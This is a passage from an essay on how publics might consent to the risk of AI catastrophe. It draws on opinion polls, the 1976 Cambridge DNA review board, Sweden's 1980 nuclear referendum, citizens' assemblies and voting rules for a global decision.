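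This is far more cautious than the models' conclusions. In Bostrom's simplest model, 20 extra years for someone with 40 years left would justify a risk of up to 33 per cent, before counting any benefit to the climate. Häggström guessed that the average person would call even a 1 per cent risk absurd, and he may be right about roughly half of Australians. The other half apparently didn't rule out that risk, so no single policy can satisfy both groups.

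Some of the refusals may be protests against trading lives for benefits at all. Economists often discard such answers from their surveys, but these answers would still count as refusals in a vote. It also matters what respondents took "catastrophic" to mean. Noetel mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes, which could kill enormous numbers of people without ending humanity. Someone who refuses a 1 per cent chance of those would presumably refuse the same chance of extinction.

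In the same survey, 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support a delay of fifty years. Bostrom would point out that people die during a delay. If AI would otherwise have prevented every death in those ten years, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by almost 8 percentage points to save as many people now alive as would die waiting. The delay in the survey cuts the risk by 4.5 points. The 80 per cent may doubt that AI would save so many people, they may care about future generations, or they may not have thought about what people could lose by waiting.

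Noetel gives more prominence to the finding that 94 per cent of respondents said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. By his reckoning, expert forecasts imply that it is at least 4,000 times as dangerous. The finding is weak evidence about acceptance because respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, as they did in the questions about climate change and delay.

### Changing the alternatives and the information

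People accept options rather than risks, so a pollster can change their answers by changing the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between two of three options at a time: mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI, no regulation, and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| Choice offered | Preferred first option | Preferred second option |
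|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63 per cent of voters want a ban, while an AI company could cite a figure of only 21 per cent. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Most of those respondents did not choose the ban, but they weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. The AI Policy Institute described the alternative, a set of standards, as including guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, so voters may have expected the same protection with fewer drawbacks. Many might return to supporting a ban if they learned that no such guardrails existed.

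The Australian philanthropic foundation Minderoo (2026) got a similar result. Its respondents preferred a "balanced" approach to regulation, but when the foundation offered only strict or minimal rules, 69 per cent chose strict rules.

What people hear beforehand can also change their answers. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk about the danger of AI, followed by a moderated discussion and questions. The audience estimated the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, reports that the median estimate of the 89 people who answered both times rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from a few wide brackets and the median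 moved up by one bracket, while the average rose by only 6 points. But nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, whereas two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

The moderator raised counterarguments, but no opposing speaker shared the stage, and the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. So the result doesn't show what the public would think after a fair hearing, though it does show how easily the organizers of a hearing could influence newcomers within about an hour. The survey also asked how confident people were in their estimates and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, but it didn't ask what probability of catastrophe they would accept.

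Researchers at the University of Maryland use a fairer method. They give respondents a briefing and the best arguments for and against a proposal, after experts on each side have checked the material. In the summer of 2025, 74 per cent of 1,202 Americans who had gone through this process wanted their country to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81 per cent a year earlier. Researchers could use the same method to present people with several estimates of extinction risk, Bostrom's argument about deaths during a delay and a choice of several policies. The results would be much better evidence than most existing polls, but they would not give the public the power to stop anyone.

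### The residents who judged DNA research

Cambridge, Massachusetts, once gave a small group of residents both the information and a real chance to influence the outcome. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments, in which biologists move genes from one organism to another. Critics feared that altered bacteria might escape and make people ill. Harvard biologists disagreed in public. George Wald, a Nobel laureate, opposed the laboratory, while Mark Ptashne wanted to work in it.

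The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. In July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the pause. Both universities complied. The city manager then appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun who worked in a hospital, a doctor, a structural engineer, a community activist and a philosopher of science. None of them did recombinant DNA research.

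The city had asked them whether the experiments would endanger public health. They spent roughly 100 hours on the question over about four months. They heard from scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which supporters and opponents of the research cross-examined each other. Pamuk now proposes a similar process for science courts.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, under stricter conditions than the federal guidelines required. It wanted better training for laboratory staff, extra tests on the bacteria and a city committee to oversee the work. The council made the recommendations law the next month. In its report, the board argued that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept that risk.

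This is about as close to public acceptance as any city has come with a new science. The research had stopped while the residents deliberated, so a refusal would have had consequences. The residents could also attach conditions, which made their answer better than a plain yes or no. Scientists who had expected ignorant laypeople to shut down their work were wrong, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main biotechnology centres. None of the disasters that critics feared has happened, which reflects well on the decision, although the board couldn't have known that at the time.

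But eight people picked by an official can't represent a city of about 100,000. Bacteria can also spread beyond the city, and nobody consulted neighbouring Somerville.

### Sweden's nuclear referendum

Sweden asked everybody. On 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, its citizens voted on the future of nuclear power. Six reactors were running, and another six were complete or under construction. The ballot offered three options:

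| Option | Main supporters | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity allows | Conservatives | 18.9% |
| 2. The same, with more energy saving and public ownership of nuclear plants | Social Democrats and Liberals | 39.1% |
| 3. Build no more, and close the six running reactors within ten years | Centre Party and Communists | 38.7% |

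The other 3.3 per cent handed in blank ballots. Options 1 and 2 had almost the same wording on nuclear power itself. A common explanation for having both is that the Social Democrats didn't want to campaign alongside the Conservatives.

In Sweden's referendum on nuclear power, about 97 per cent of voters chose a phase-out, since every option included one. About 58 per cent chose to double the number of running reactors first. Turnout was about 76 per cent, so apathy wasn't the problem. Party leaders had settled a large part of the question when they wrote the ballot, which had no option for Swedes who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently or shut it down at once.

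The referendum was advisory. Parliament responded by setting a 2010 deadline for closing the last reactor, then abandoned it in 1997. Sweden closed the first of its twelve reactors in 1999, and in 2010 parliament voted to allow new ones to replace those still running. Six of the twelve still operate. One could see this as a betrayal of the voters or as a sensible adjustment to new facts about climate change. Swedish politicians could revisit the decision for decades because no reactor had caused a national catastrophe in the meantime.

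A referendum on AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose voters could choose to launch superintelligence next year under private ownership, next year under public ownership, or in ten years. A large majority might vote for next year, and every voter would appear to have accepted a launch.

### Comparing the procedures

The four main ways of asking a public have different strengths:

| Procedure | Can it refuse? | Is it informed? | Who is included? | Can it change its mind? |
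|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | No | Seldom | A sample, usually from one country | Yes, whenever somebody repeats it |
| Referendum | Yes, if the result is binding and the ballot includes a refusal | It depends on the campaign | Adult citizens who vote | Yes, but repeat votes are rare |
| Legislature | Yes | Yes, through staff, committees and hearings | Citizens, through representatives | Yes, by repealing a law |
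| Citizens' assembly | Only if a law gives its verdict force | Yes, over weeks or months | Usually 50 to 150 residents, chosen by lottery | Yes, if the organisers reconvene it |

A legislature does better on these tests than any other single institution. But voters choose representatives on many issues, including taxes and hospitals. If they rank AI below unemployment, as Trippenbach and his co-authors found, a politician can ignore their views on extinction without losing her seat. Meanwhile, companies concerned only with AI can lobby her.

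A country can make up for some of these faults by combining procedures. In 2016 Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens, selected to reflect the population and chaired by a judge. After five weekends on abortion, they recommended ending the country's constitutional ban. A parliamentary committee examined their proposals, parliament called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters chose to end the ban. This process gave the assembly's members time to learn about the issue and still let every citizen vote against the change. A similar process would suit AI. An assembly could work out what risk it would accept and on what conditions, and a legislature or referendum could decide whether to adopt its answer.

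The table's last column can mislead because these procedures can all reverse a ban on superintelligence, but not a launch that has caused human extinction. The public would therefore have to accept the risk in stages, with a new chance to refuse before each more dangerous step. A vote in 2026 to permit whatever companies build by 2036 would fall short of informed consent, because voters wouldn't know what they were permitting.

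### Have AI companies let the public decide anything?

AI companies have experimented with public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tests ways for the public to steer technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules and compared it with one trained on the company's own. It later took a principle on respecting the rights of disabled people from the exercise and added it to the rules for its commercial models. The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said the results were not meant to be binding.

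These projects showed that ordinary people can produce usable rules, and one project slightly changed a product. None of them was binding on a developer. Participants could influence what a chatbot should say, but they couldn't stop anyone from building a more powerful one. The OECD's consultation on thresholds was closer to the question of what level of AI risk is acceptable, but it reached only 45 people and had no power over any company.

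A company could go further without waiting for a law. It could publish its estimate of the chance of catastrophe before a risky training run, let critics challenge the estimate in front of a randomly selected panel, and promise not to start the run if the panel refused to approve it. The promise would be hard to enforce and rivals could carry on, but the company would learn whether its arguments persuade people who aren't its shareholders.

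### One country's decision, everyone's risk

In 1980 Swedes voted on the future of their nuclear power stations, including Barsebäck, which stood about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. Danes could see it across the water and campaigned for years to have it closed, but they had no vote. An AI catastrophe would affect the whole world, so even a unanimous American referendum would exclude most of the people at risk, since Americans make up about 4 per cent of humanity.

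That is a good reason for a global decision, but the countries that matter most may be the least interested in one. The leading developers of advanced AI are in the United States and China. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents preferred national regulation of AI to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. Americans and Chinese may feel that they have more to lose by sharing control, although the experiment didn't test this.

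Even if governments agreed to decide together, any rule except unanimity would expose very large numbers of people to a risk they had refused.

| Rule for permitting a launch | People who could refuse and still be exposed |
|---|---|
| Majority of the world's people | Almost 4 billion |
| Two-thirds of the world's people | Up to 2.7 billion |
| Nine-tenths of the world's people | Up to 800 million |
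| Majority of UN member states, with one vote each | More than 7 billion |
| All UN member states | Everyone whose government agreed against their wishes |

The figure for a majority of states is so high because countries' populations differ so much. The 97 smallest of the United Nations' 193 members are a majority but hold less than 4 per cent of the world's population. The European Union has a milder version of this problem, and for many decisions it requires the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. A similar rule for AI would stop small states from outvoting most of humanity and a few populous states from outvoting most others. But if the rule required nine-tenths of the population, India or China could block a launch alone, since each has more than a sixth of the world's people. A government's vote is also poor evidence that its citizens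 agree if they can't remove it.

A supermajority rule protects cautious people only if the starting point is a prohibition, as the Statement on Superintelligence proposes. A minority of 34 per cent can block a launch that needs two-thirds support, but if the ban is what needs two-thirds support, the same share can block the ban and leave everyone who refused the risk exposed. No worldwide ban exists, and the developers and governments that want to go ahead don't need anyone's agreement. For people who would refuse the risk, the starting point may therefore matter more than whether the threshold is 51 or 67 per cent.

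A stricter rule can also harm people. If nine-tenths of the world's people must agree, just over a tenth can keep a possible cure from patients who would gladly take the risk, and if everyone must agree, a single person can. A partial answer is to use different rules for different systems. An ordinary majority might be enough for an AI that designs medicines and can't threaten people who never use it, while a system that could end human history would need much broader agreement. Dying patients would then have a better chance of a cure, without making it easier to approve systems that endanger everyone else.

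Treaties normally bind only the states that join them. If 190 countries ratified a ban on superintelligence but a country with a leading AI company stayed out, the people of those 190 countries would still be exposed to a risk they had refused. Similarly, a treaty that allowed a launch under agreed conditions would not mean that people outside its member countries had consented to the risk.

Some treaties allow a majority to bind reluctant members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is one example. If its parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals they already control, and the new limits bind every party. Countries accepted this partly because the treaty restricted trade with those that stayed outside, and because substitutes for the chemicals became available. An AI treaty might copy the trade restrictions by cutting off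 non-members' supply of advanced chips. But if countries want superintelligence to gain an advantage over everyone else, no government can easily offer its rivals a substitute.
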